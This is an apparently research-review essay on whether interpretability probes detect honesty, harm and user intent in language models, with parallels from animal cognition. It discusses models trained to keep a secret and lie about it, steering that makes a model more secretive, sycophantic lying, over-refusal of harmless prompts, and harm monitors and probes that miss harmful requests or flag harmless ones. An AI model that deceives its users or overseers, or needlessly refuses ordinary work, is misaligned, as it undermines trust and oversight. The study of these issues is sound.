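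Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 activations per token at each layer, which leaves plenty of room for such sums. The probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all the datasets also cannot be tracking literal truth alone, because to succeed on them it had to rank true statements as honest in ordinary contexts and as dishonest when the user had asked for false ones.

Testing the probe on a kind of lie missing from its training data would help to show whether the model has a general representation of honesty or a patchwork of narrower features that each cover some kinds of lie. The probe should succeed on the new kind if the representation is general, and should otherwise fail unless one of the narrower features happens to cover it. Katz and Wright used the same reasoning in their transfer tests.

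Anthropic tested whether training open-weight models to report their lies transfers to new kinds of lie. Its researchers used 12 ways of getting the models to lie and trained on half of them. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds used in training but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. The detectors were whole models rather than linear probes, so the result does not rule out a general honesty direction in the models' activations. It does show that training on varied lies does not always produce full transfer to other kinds.

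Linear probes did somewhat better in *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026). Probes trained on one of six datasets averaged 0.732 on the other five, and probes trained on five averaged 0.850 on the sixth. This resembles the improvement in pigeons and monkeys as their training sets grew, which suggests that some of what the probes learn is shared across datasets. But the probes scored 0.983 on datasets they had trained on, so transfer was still far from complete.

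Natarajan and colleagues suggest that researchers may do better to stop looking for one general probe. They trained probes with instructions about particular kinds of deception, such as evasion, bluffing or white lies, and tested them on ten datasets. The standard probe averaged 0.689, and the best single probe chosen in advance averaged 0.721. Picking the best specialised probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797.

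Choosing a probe after seeing the scores gives specialised probes an advantage, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be high by chance. To check for this, the researchers chose the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It was also the best there 45 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent expected by chance. In another test, on artificial examples of 16 kinds of deception, the probe designed for each kind beat the standard probe on 12 of the 16. The differences between probes are therefore partly real. Even so, 0.797 is far below the scores of at least 0.993 that probes reached on nine of the ten datasets when trained on the same dataset.

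Evidence from Ying and colleagues also suggests something between a single representation of truth and a separate one for each type. They removed the information that predicted one type of truth and retrained probes on the others. Those probes still worked on their own type but transferred to only some of the rest. A mathematical model fitted to these results gave the most weight to directions shared by three to six domains, and the researchers describe the underlying structure as "patchwork".

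A model could represent honesty without using a single direction, since the concept could take up several dimensions or the linear representation hypothesis could be wrong. People may also recognise a bluff and a white lie by different signs. But a probe trained on every known type of lie is evidence only about those types, unless it also works on a new one. The evidence that the five types of truth share a representation is fairly good, though the probe may instead be tracking likelihood or compliance. The evidence for a single representation of honesty that also covers sycophancy is much weaker.

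### Lies and honest answers in the same words

A model that knows how to make a dangerous pathogen may say "I do not know the answer" to avoid helping. It may also say this in other cases because it does not know. Comparing these cases is a good test of whether a probe detects lying, because the wording of the answer is the same in both.

One dataset in Liars' Bench contains such denials. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found that a standard linear probe scored only 0.13 or 0.14 on it, depending on the layer, but a probe trained on half of the dataset and tested on the other half scored at least 0.94. The information needed to separate the two groups was therefore available, although the standard probe ranked them backwards. More flexible probes had the same problem, so linearity is probably not the main cause.

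Al Zami and colleagues tested how well wording alone could separate lies from honest answers in this dataset. Nearly all the lies denied knowledge, while most of the honest answers did not. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge, without using any activations, gave an AUROC of 0.916. They therefore selected the 190 replies from Llama 3.3 70B that read exactly "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest.

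They first tried directions based on role-play, subtracting a model's average activations when it played honest characters from its average when it played deceptive ones. Their three main versions scored between 0.71 and 0.72 on the identical replies. The best 2.5 percent of random directions scored at least 0.733, higher than all three. Random directions can score this well because the lies and honest denials answer different questions, and many features of the activations vary with the question.

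The researchers then built a direction for knowledge. They asked 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details about real places, and gave the same written denial as the reply to each. The table compares the resulting direction with random ones on four models:

| Model | Knowledge direction | Top 2.5% of random directions start at |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
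| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The direction clearly beat the random directions on Llama and Mistral, barely beat them on Qwen, and failed to beat them on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. It may track topic or form as well as knowledge, because questions that someone can answer differ in both from questions that nobody can. A classifier given only the text of the training questions could tell the two kinds apart 95 percent of the time.

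Even a perfect knowledge direction should give a high score to a model that knows the answer, whether the model states it or lies, so it would not be an honesty direction. Detecting a lie requires combining what the model knows with what it says. Al Zami and colleagues' results show that a probe can appear to do this while mostly detecting the words.

### Lies learned in training

Most of these experiments use prompts to make a model lie, but the more worrying case is a model that has learned to hide something. Researchers study this by training models to conceal a particular fact or habit. Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) point out that such a model may not be lying. If training teaches it to say that the sky is green, it may come to believe it, or it may repeat the words without any belief about the sky. A probe that finds no lie could then be right.

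Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to have a secret and deny it, and looked for evidence of the hidden belief in the models' written reasoning. In one set, each model learned either that the user was female or that the user was male, and learned to deny knowing this. To check whether the belief affected anything else, the researchers asked for translations into French, in which some verb forms depend on the speaker's gender. A model that believed the user was female wrote "je suis allée", the feminine form of "I went". On new questions of this kind, models made from Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the intended belief 78 percent of the time. This test resembles Penn and colleagues' requirement that an animal use a concept in further inferences.

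The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of lies and honest answers that a detector classifies correctly. Guessing gives 50 percent:

| Detector | Lies from prompts | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 85% | 52% |
| Probe trained on replies to "Did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

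These are median scores. The AUROCs fell less sharply, to 0.75 for both probes, so part of the problem was that cutoffs chosen on ordinary text did not suit the new models. The cutoff also mattered for a well-known probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which had reportedly caught at least 96 percent of lies while flagging 1 percent of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found an error in how its published code set the cutoff, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73 percent.

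To test whether training itself had caused the drop, they also ran a control in which they gave untrained models written instructions to keep the gender secret. The probe that uses "Did you lie?" still reached 85 percent, so training probably caused its lower score on the trained models. The other two detectors were close to chance even with the written instructions, so they seem to have difficulty with this kind of lie whether it comes from training or instructions.

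A separate AI model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 82 percent. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies for which the reasoning revealed the lying model's belief, which favoured a detector that reads reasoning. They also acknowledge a deeper circularity, because testing a lie detector requires models known to be lying, and establishing that a model is lying is itself a form of lie detection. Tests can therefore include only lies that someone can already detect by other means.

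Detectors did better on prompted lies from more capable models in a comparison of 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. That is some reason to expect better scores on newer models, but the comparison did not include trained lies. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, though the detectors may still be useful as part of an audit.

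### Whether the model uses the direction

Steering changes a model's activations along a direction to see whether its output changes. Ying and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Domain-specific directions raised the log of the ratio of these probabilities by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If these are natural logs, the domain-specific directions raised the odds of the correct answer by about 5 percent and the general direction lowered them by about 7 percent.

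Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of domain-specific directions, and that the model uses only the domain-specific ones. That would fit the patchwork explanation. But every question in the test was factual, which favoured directions for facts, and the sycophancy direction did even worse than the general one. A fairer comparison would also steer a model while a confident user pressed it to accept a wrong answer.

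Nyoma had less success. At first, adding a deception direction seemed to make the model lie about all eight facts in the test. But the measure counted any reply that lacked the correct word as a lie, and many replies made no sense. For example, the model answered "Snowfall" instead of "Everest". When Nyoma counted only plausible false answers, the count fell to zero. Subtracting the direction from a lying model also did not restore the correct answer for any of the eight facts.

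Successful steering can also be misleading evidence that a model represents honesty. Al Zami and colleagues gave a model an unfavourable fact and a reason to hide it, then added one of their role-play directions. The average disclosure score fell from 0.48 to 0.20, where 1 means full disclosure, and two random directions had no such effect. But the model also took on the manner of the deceptive characters, so the direction may have changed its speaking style and made it more secretive only as a side effect.

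A model may also recognise deception without using the same direction when it deceives. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports probes that scored 0.92 to 0.96 when two models judged whether something was deceptive. When the models wrote deceptive replies, the probes scored 0.66 to 0.69, which random directions could match. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports that being able to detect deception does not guarantee being able to control it.

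Models may still use a representation of honesty despite these failures. Adding the same quantity to every activation can push a model into a state it would never reach by itself, as Nyoma's nonsensical answers suggest. A less disruptive test would copy activations from an honest reply into a dishonest reply to the same question, with identical wording up to that point, much as Lepori and colleagues swapped the colours of objects. If the model then told the truth, in cases of bluffing and flattery as well as questions of fact, there would be much stronger evidence that it uses a single representation of honesty.

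## Claims that a model represents harm

Developers could use a probe for harm to block dangerous requests before a model answers them. Researchers often train such probes on harmful requests from a dataset such as AdvBench and everyday instructions from one such as Alpaca. The two datasets differ in much more than harm, so a probe can use those other differences to separate them, just as an honesty probe can use the preceding prompt to separate lies from true statements.

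### What accompanies harm in the data

Harmful requests tend to contain alarming words, concern forbidden topics, take a certain form and sound hostile, and models tend to refuse them. Any of these cues can occur without harm, and harm can occur without any of them. All the examples here are invented except the one about Python, a programming language:

| Cue | Harmless request with the cue | Harmful request without it |
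|---|---|---|
| Alarming words | How do I kill a Python process? | How do I get my aunt to sign over her flat while she is ill? |
| Forbidden topic | When did the first computer virus appear? | Would anyone notice if I stopped paying into the staff pension? |
| Form of the request | Write step-by-step instructions for baking bread | I wonder what my aunt's bank asks callers to prove who they are |
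| Negative tone | I hate my boss. How do I resign? | Write a cheerful letter asking pensioners to invest in my fake charity |
| Refusal | Any harmless request the model refuses | Any harmful request the model answers |

Prompt length alone can partly distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, found that a classifier given only prompt length could separate AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC of 0.688.

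Refusals also correlate with alarming words. *XSTest* (2023) introduced a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as asking how to blow up a balloon, and found that several leading models of the time refused some of them. It attributed these refusals to oversensitivity to particular words and phrases.

### Designs that separate harm from its cues

To separate harm from refusal, researchers need all four combinations of harmful or harmless requests with refusals or answers:

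| Request | Model's response | Score if the probe tracks harm | Score if it tracks refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | refuses | high | high |
| Harmful | answers | high | low |
| Harmless | refuses | low | high |
| Harmless | answers | low | low |

The first and last rows cannot distinguish the two explanations, and they are the most common cases because models usually behave as intended.

Matched pairs control for the other cues. "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a person?" share the same form and alarming word, but only the second is harmful. Researchers should report results on such pairs separately. Suppose, for example, that a detector flags every request containing a word from a list of alarming words. The test has 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, including ten matched pairs. In one of these pairs, the harmless request uses a milder word.

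| Requests | Harmful ones flagged | Harmless ones flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 86 of 90 | 2 of 90 | 0.967 |
| Matched pairs | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.550 |
| All requests | 96 of 100 | 11 of 100 | 0.925 |

For a detector that only says yes or no, the AUROC is (1 + share of harmful requests flagged − share of harmless requests flagged)/2. On the whole test, the detector flags 96 percent of harmful requests and 11 percent of harmless ones, so its AUROC is (1 + 0.96 − 0.11)/2 = 0.925. This overall score is high even though the detector is close to chance on the matched pairs, because only 1 percent of the comparisons behind the score involve two requests from those pairs.

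Filtering is another way to remove word cues. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) started with 161,430 harmful prompts and repeatedly kept the half that a word-based classifier was worst at distinguishing from harmless ones. Filtering produces large test sets without handwritten pairs, but it removes only the cues that the classifier could use.

### Harmfulness and refusal inside a model

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that adding one direction to a model's activations could make it refuse harmless requests, such as one about the health benefits of yoga. Researchers often assumed that this direction also represented harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues tested this assumption in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), using both harmful and harmless requests, some that the model refused and some that it accepted in each category.

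One study compared a model's activations at two places, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting. At each place, the study used harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered as two reference groups, and checked which group other requests resembled. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the harmful group, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless group. At the end of the prompt, the requests grouped by whether the model refused them.

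Zhao and colleagues then built a direction for harmfulness and one for refusal. Adding either to the activations made models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two directions apart, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to which the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No":

| Direction | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| None added | "No" | "Certainly" |
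| Harmfulness added | "Certainly" | not part of the comparison |
| Harmfulness reversed | not part of the comparison | "No" |
| Refusal added | usually "No" | "No" |

The harmfulness direction does more than make the model produce words of refusal, since it makes the model refuse a harmless request but answer "Certainly" when asked whether the same request is harmful. The refusal direction seems shallower, since it produced "No" even when the question was about making a bomb. In an online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that "No" is an answer to the question, not a refusal. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may simply trigger words associated with refusing.

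This is good evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate, but the harmfulness direction could still represent dangerous topics rather than harm. A model that mistook a cake recipe for something to do with explosives might also refuse it and say it could cause harm. The harmless requests that models refused are some evidence against this, because such requests often contain alarming words, but they resembled the harmless group. Matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topic would test this more directly.

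Later studies support the separation. *HARC* (2026) found it in five model families. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that probes can already distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in base models, so the information is not just a by-product of training a model to refuse. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that models that lose much of their ability to produce harmful replies can still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks.

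*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) applied the two-by-two design to diffusion language models, which fill in a reply over several passes. Its classifier scored requests from 0 to 1, with a median of 0.9984 for harmful requests that the model answered and 0.0079 for harmless requests that it refused. But a tenth of these refused harmless requests scored above about 0.92, so information about refusal may still contribute to some scores.

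The direction also depends on how researchers extract it. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) used two methods on the same layer of the same model and got directions 73 degrees apart, although both separated harmful from harmless requests well. Referring to "the" harm direction without stating the extraction method is therefore misleading.

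A separate representation of harm does not necessarily make a better safety monitor. Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard, a monitor based on such a representation. On one model, it caught 75 percent of a difficult class of harmful prompts, while a dedicated safety model caught 17.8 percent. But a monitor can catch more harmful prompts just by flagging more prompts overall. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared such monitors with the models' own refusals at the same false-alarm rate, and the monitors' advantage disappeared.

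### Probes that learned surface patterns

Other researchers doubted that the probes detected harm at all. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models and got over 98 percent accuracy on new requests from the collections used for training. On harmful requests from other collections, accuracy fell to between zero and 43 percent. A baseline that only counted words and short phrases usually scored above 95 percent on the original collections, nearly as well as the probes.

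To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had a language model replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its structure. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then paraphrased these harmless requests to change the structure too. The table gives the percentage of requests from AdvBench that the probes classified correctly:

| Model | Original (harmful) | Content replaced (harmless) | Paraphrased (harmless) |
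|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

The probes flagged about three quarters of the requests that had the old structure but harmless content, and few of the paraphrased ones, so they were evidently relying on the form of the request. They also relied on alarming words, since they flagged 40 to 80 percent of XSTest's harmless requests.

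The probes may have failed because of their training data, not because of the models. Their training didn't teach them that a harmless request can have the same form as a harmful one, just as training with two pictures didn't teach pigeons to ignore the particular pictures. When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether requests were safe, the models were right at least 96.5 percent of the time. They conclude that the models understand harm and the probes fail to use that understanding. But the requests they asked about came from ordinary harmful and harmless collections, where a model could do well by noticing alarming words. Asking about the altered requests would have been a better test.

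David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, improved probes by adding an instruction to classify the request. On Llama, the average AUROC rose by 3.8 points with the labels "malicious" and "benign", and by 3.6 points with the labels "A" and "B". Most of the improvement therefore came from asking the model to classify something. David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect real harmfulness.

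### What matched pairs add

The most thorough test with matched pairs comes from Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, who reviewed 450 of them by hand. In each pair, a harmful request and a legitimate one share a topic and a similar form. One might ask for help spreading a malicious program, for example, and the other for help analysing it after an attack. Schwarz trained probes on AdvBench and Alpaca and tested them unchanged on 70 of the pairs:

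| Classifier | AUROC on ordinary test | AUROC on matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on five models | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Classifiers using only text | 0.976–0.987 | 0.535–0.567 |

The probes did much worse on the pairs than on the ordinary test, but still clearly better than the text classifiers, so the activations carried some relevant information beyond the words. The ordinary test took its harmless requests, which contain alarming words, from XSTest and its harmful requests from AdvBench, so the two sets could still differ in form. Using only the harmless half of a matched test does not remove such differences.

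On Llama, the harmful request scored higher than its partner in 58 of 70 pairs, or 83 percent, although the AUROC was 0.701. A topic can raise or lower both scores in a pair. Suppose a harmful request about malware scores 9 and its harmless partner scores 8, while a harmful request about fraud scores 6 and its harmless partner scores 5. The probe ranks both pairs correctly, but it also ranks the harmless malware request above the harmful fraud request. A safety monitor must use one cutoff for all topics. Schwarz's cutoffs, chosen to catch about 95 percent of ordinary harmful requests, blocked between 48 and 69 of the 70 legitimate requests.

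Training on matched pairs raised the AUROC to at least 0.980 on other pairs. However, a classifier that used only words then reached 0.955, which suggests that the pairs contained word cues. If harmful requests often contain "deploy" and legitimate ones often contain "analyse", a classifier can learn those words instead of harm. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) provides better evidence. On a version of XSTest with matched wording, a probe of one model reached 0.99, while a probe limited to surface features reached 0.54.

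### Full transfer across kinds of harm

Full transfer would mean that a probe trained on some kinds of harm does equally well on others. Invented pairs show what a test could include:

| Change from training | Harmful request | Harmless partner |
|---|---|---|
| Physical to financial harm | Move my gran's savings where she can't reach them | Move my gran's savings where thieves can't reach them |
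| Act to omission | Write a lease that leaves out the gas leak | Write a lease that leaves out the garden shed |
| Harm to the user to harm to others | How can I bet my flatmate's rent without him noticing? | How can I pay my flatmate's rent without him noticing? |
| English to another language | The same requests, written by a fluent speaker | The same partners, written by a fluent speaker |

Training and test pairs would both need matched partners, so that a probe could not succeed by noticing that one group was about crime.

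The evidence on kinds of harm is indirect. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained a separate probe for each of 55 kinds, and most did well. But each probe learned from only ten harmful examples and ten everyday instructions, so it could have done well by detecting the topic alone. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary between categories more than refusal directions do. Orgad and colleagues found that models use some of the same parameters to produce malware, hate speech and other harmful replies. This suggests a shared mechanism for producing harmful content, which may differ from the mechanism for recognising it.

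Researchers have mostly studied omissions and harm to third parties by looking at models' answers. *OMIT the Action* (2026) describes an earlier finding that language models judge harmful acts more severely than equally harmful omissions, and that this difference is larger in models than in people. That finding rests on only 13 pairs of scenarios. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, report that models often give more weight to harm to others than to the same harm to oneself. A probe might find the same differences, but neither result establishes that it would.

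Researchers have tested transfer across languages more directly. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) studied three models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in languages with plenty of online text, but 43.9 percent in languages with little. A harmfulness direction derived from the first group of languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in the second, usually with an AUROC above 0.85. Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models often represent the harm but fail to act on it.

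Balani and Panda objected that the harmless requests in that test were too easy. They trained probes in English and tested them in nine other languages, once with Alpaca's instructions as the harmless requests and once with XSTest's. Five of the results for Qwen2.5 7B show the difference:

| Language | AUROC with easy harmless requests | AUROC with similar harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
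| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Poor translation could explain the drop, so the researchers translated the prompts back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. The Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese prompts matched about equally well, but the AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and by only 0.039 and 0.019 in the other two. This does not fully rule out translation errors, because a matched request can depend on one word. If a translator renders "kill a process" with a verb used only for living things, the request's meaning may change even if the rest is translated correctly.

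The results still show that success with easy requests does not establish transfer. *Minionese* (2026) also found that probes could detect harmfulness except in the languages with the least text, and attributes this to the model's representation of harm breaking down. Moving from conversation to using software tools seems to cause less trouble. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that information about harm was still present after that change, although the directions were not identical.

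### Evaluating moral competence

A model can also judge harm correctly for the wrong reasons. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. They argue that tests need to measure competence because it helps predict what a model will do in future. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the danger that Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, in which a model imitates moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it.

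*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes in its summary of the roadmap that moral judgements also depend on many considerations at once. One test of competence would be to change one detail of a case at a time. If a doctor shares a patient's records, changing whether the patient consented should affect the judgement, but changing the colour of the folder should not.

Many tests make the relevant details too obvious. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticises scenarios that point out the moral issues, much as alarming words signal harm. Its own method tests whether a model can identify the relevant features, weigh them, give reasons, reach a coherent judgement and recognise when it needs more information.

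Liga and colleagues looked for competence inside 14 models. They used 227 pairs of short phrases that differed in a moral standard (such as harm or fairness), a non-moral standard (such as manners or good sense), or how good a thing or situation was. The parts of the models that most affected moral judgements affected judgements of rudeness or imprudence about as much. Someone who had tested only moral phrases could have concluded that this general mechanism for judging conduct was specific to morality.

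The models distinguished the standards, choosing the same one as human raters 81 to 92 percent of the time when asked which standard a phrase concerned. In seven of eight models, removing the direction that carried this information weakened moral judgements by 2 to 11 percent. The models therefore seem to use a moral category, but only slightly. Many features that appeared to represent morality mostly responded to the word "morally" in the prompt.

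### Whether harm is a single concept

All these tests assume that the concept of harm applies to a definite set of cases. One could object that it doesn't, since people disagree about omissions, for example, and about how to compare an insult with a financial loss. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes cases in which rewording a request changed how harmful people thought it was. Schwarz adds that the right label depends on the text, the user's intent and the context, such as whether the user has permission. If the concept itself varies in these ways, a probe that transfers unevenly might still be tracking it.

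Disagreement between people about what counts as harm is a reasonable explanation for some of a probe's failures to transfer, and the rate at which people agree can serve as the benchmark. Suppose two people agree on 95 percent of cases of physical harm and 75 percent of cases of harm by omission. A probe that matches one person's labels on 94 percent of the physical cases and 74 percent of the omissions does about as well as the other person. If it matches 94 percent and 55 percent, disagreement explains only part of the drop.

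The objection does not explain why a probe would flag "How do I kill a Python process?", because nobody thinks that request is harmful. It also does not explain why a probe does well in English and close to chance in Amharic, since a plainly harmful request is still harmful when translated. If harm is several related concepts, a model might represent it well by representing each concept separately. Each concept would then need its own matched pairs, and success with violence would be little evidence of success with fraud.

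## Claims that a model represents what the user intends

A locksmith and a burglar can ask the same question about a lock, so a model that judges harm may also have to judge what the user is after. Intent matters for ordinary requests too. Suppose a user has ten minutes left to apply for a job. She says so, pastes in her cover letter and asks, "Do you have any thoughts on this?" A model could track at least four things, each of which leads to a different reply:

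| What the model tracks | Its reply |
|---|---|
| What she wrote | "Yes, I do." |
| What people usually want after such words | A page of advice on tone and structure |
| What she would approve of | "This is excellent. They'd be lucky to have you." |
| What she wants | "You've misspelled the company's name." |

In most conversations, a model will give much the same reply whether it tracks what the user wants, what usually follows the user's words, or what raters approve of, so in each case it will seem to track what the user wants. Training on text rewards a model for predicting what usually follows certain words. Training on people's ratings rewards it for whatever they approve of, which may encourage sycophantic lying.

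### Reading minds or reading behaviour

Comparative psychologists have argued about a similar problem since 1978, when Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states such as seeing, wanting and believing. In an experiment from 2000, low-ranking chimpanzees avoided food that a dominant rival had seen. They may have understood that the rival had seen the food and wanted it. But critics suggested that the rival, which was free to approach the food, had simply scared them away.

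In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) showed apes of three species scenes in which a person wrongly believed that an object was in a certain place. The apes looked there in anticipation of his search, although they knew the object was gone. They may have understood his belief, but they could also have followed the rule that people search for things where they last saw them.

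Penn and Povinelli argue that one can write such a rule for every positive result. Experimenters usually change what someone can see by changing something visible, such as which way the person faces. An animal that responds to the visible change will behave just like one that infers a mental state. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes similarly proposes that ordinary memory and attention can produce behaviour that looks like mind-reading.

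Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, replies that a result can fit an explanation without supporting it. Suppose a runner weighs 50 kilograms before and after a marathon, on a scale that registers only changes of a kilogram or more. Because the scale would have shown a loss of five kilograms, the readings are good evidence that she did not lose that much, but they are no evidence against a loss of 600 grams.

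Halina argues that the experiments support the mind-reading hypothesis because it predicted their results and could have turned out wrong. She argues that they don't support the behaviour-reading hypothesis, because its defenders write the rule after seeing the result and would also count a negative result in their favour. In her view, researchers need to take a rival rule seriously only if it has independent support, as the rule based on fear of dominant chimpanzees did.

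Halina is right that a rule invented afterwards gains no support from fitting the data. But her standard also counts against some of the experiments. Apes would look in the same places whether they tracked beliefs or followed a rule about where people last saw things, so the false-belief experiment is a demanding test of whether apes anticipate the search but a weak test of how they do it.

With language models, the rival explanation already has independent support, since their training rewards them for learning the usual meaning of a request.

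### The barrier experiment

In 1998, Heyes proposed a test in which an animal first tries on two pairs of goggles, one that it can see through and one that it cannot. The pairs differ visibly only in colour. The animal then watches someone else wear one of them, and has only its own experience to tell it whether that person can see. In 2019, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, adapted the idea for 47 apes, with a barrier instead of goggles:

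1. An experimenter spent about five minutes moving food and other objects behind a new cloth barrier. Some apes met an opaque barrier, and others met one that they could see through from close up. From a distance the two looked identical.
2. The next day, after a short reminder, each ape watched a video in which an ape-like character called Kong hid an object in one of two boxes while a human actor looked on.
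3. The actor went behind the barrier. Kong moved the object to the other box, then took it away altogether.
4. The actor came back and reached between the boxes for six seconds, while an eye tracker recorded where the ape looked.

Apes that knew the barrier as opaque should expect the actor to search the first box, while apes that knew it as see-through should not, since he would have seen Kong leave with the object. Both groups watched the same video, so a rule about the actor's movements could not make them look in different places.

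The researchers scored each ape by subtracting the time it spent looking at the second box from the time it spent looking at the first, then dividing by the total. An ape that looked at the first box for three seconds and the second for one would score (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. Only 30 apes looked at either box. The 13 in the opaque group favoured the first box, and the 17 in the see-through group had no reliable preference. A difference between the groups at least this large would arise by chance about three times in 100. The researchers also measured the apes' first looks, which did not differ between the groups.

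This is moderate evidence, and there are doubts about the use of eye movements. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021) repeated the infant experiment that the ape tests were modelled on. Only about half of the 160 toddlers looked where the person was about to act. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) found that anticipatory looks differed between knowledgeable and ignorant agents in 703 adults but not in 521 toddlers. However, Kano's opaque group did replicate the earlier result with apes.

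Dogs failed a similar test in Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024), *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*. The dogs first learned which of two tunnels contained a transparent screen and which an opaque one. When the experimenter was out of sight and making chopping noises, 23 of 32 dogs went first to the tunnel they could see her through, so as a group they remembered the difference. Yet they were no more likely to follow her gaze when she looked through the transparent screen than through the opaque one. This failure is more informative because the memory check makes forgetting a poor explanation for it.

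Kano and colleagues concede that they have not ruled out one simpler explanation. The apes may have learned only whether the barrier blocks a line of sight, and then applied the rule that people search where they last had a clear view of the object. They cite some evidence against this from an experiment in which chimpanzees gestured to people in mirrors, where someone can see a thing without facing it. Even if the explanation is correct, an ape that follows this rule has used its own view through a barrier to work out what somebody else could see, which is much of what we mean by representing what another sees. The barrier experiment provides less evidence that apes represent what others want, because the actor wanted the object in both conditions.

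### A matching test for a language model

The same design works for a model if only the part of the prompt before the final message changes. Suppose Dev runs a restaurant and buys fish from either Hartley's or Moss. Suppliers can sometimes see his screen, so he tells his AI assistant that when he calls a supplier "reliable" he means the opposite. His colleague Ana uses the same assistant and doesn't know about this code. The final message is always "Hartley's is reliable. Order Friday's cod from whoever's best."

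| Sender | Code | Order if the model follows the usual meaning | Order if it always reverses "reliable" | Order if it follows the sender's intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | none | Hartley's | Hartley's | Hartley's |
| Dev | in the prompt | Hartley's | Moss | Moss |
| Ana | in the prompt, but unknown to her | Hartley's | Moss | Hartley's |

The second row rules out the possibility that the model always uses the usual meaning. The third rules out the possibility that it always substitutes one word for another, because the right order depends on what Ana knows. Each of these simpler rules gets two rows out of three right, so an average score would make both look fairly good. It is better to count only the sets in which all three answers are right. A model that follows either simple rule never gets a full set right, and one that guesses does so one time in eight. In other sets, Ana should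 know the code and Dev should not, so that the names do not give away the answer.

A tester should also word the same intent in different ways. "Anyone but Hartley's on Friday" and "Hartley's sent us grey cod again, so you know what to do" should both lead the model to order from Moss. If Dev has said nothing about either supplier and writes only "Order Friday's cod", a model that represents what he wants should treat the choice of supplier as unresolved and ask him. To distinguish what a user wants from what the user would approve of, the tester needs cases like the cover letter, where the welcome reply is not the useful one.

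A model might fail the third row because the story is hard to follow. The tester can check this by asking the model whether Ana knows the code. If it answers no but still orders from Moss, it has the information but has not used it. For a probe, the tester can compare the activations at the last token of Dev's message and Ana's. The final words are identical, so the probe cannot get the answer from them alone.

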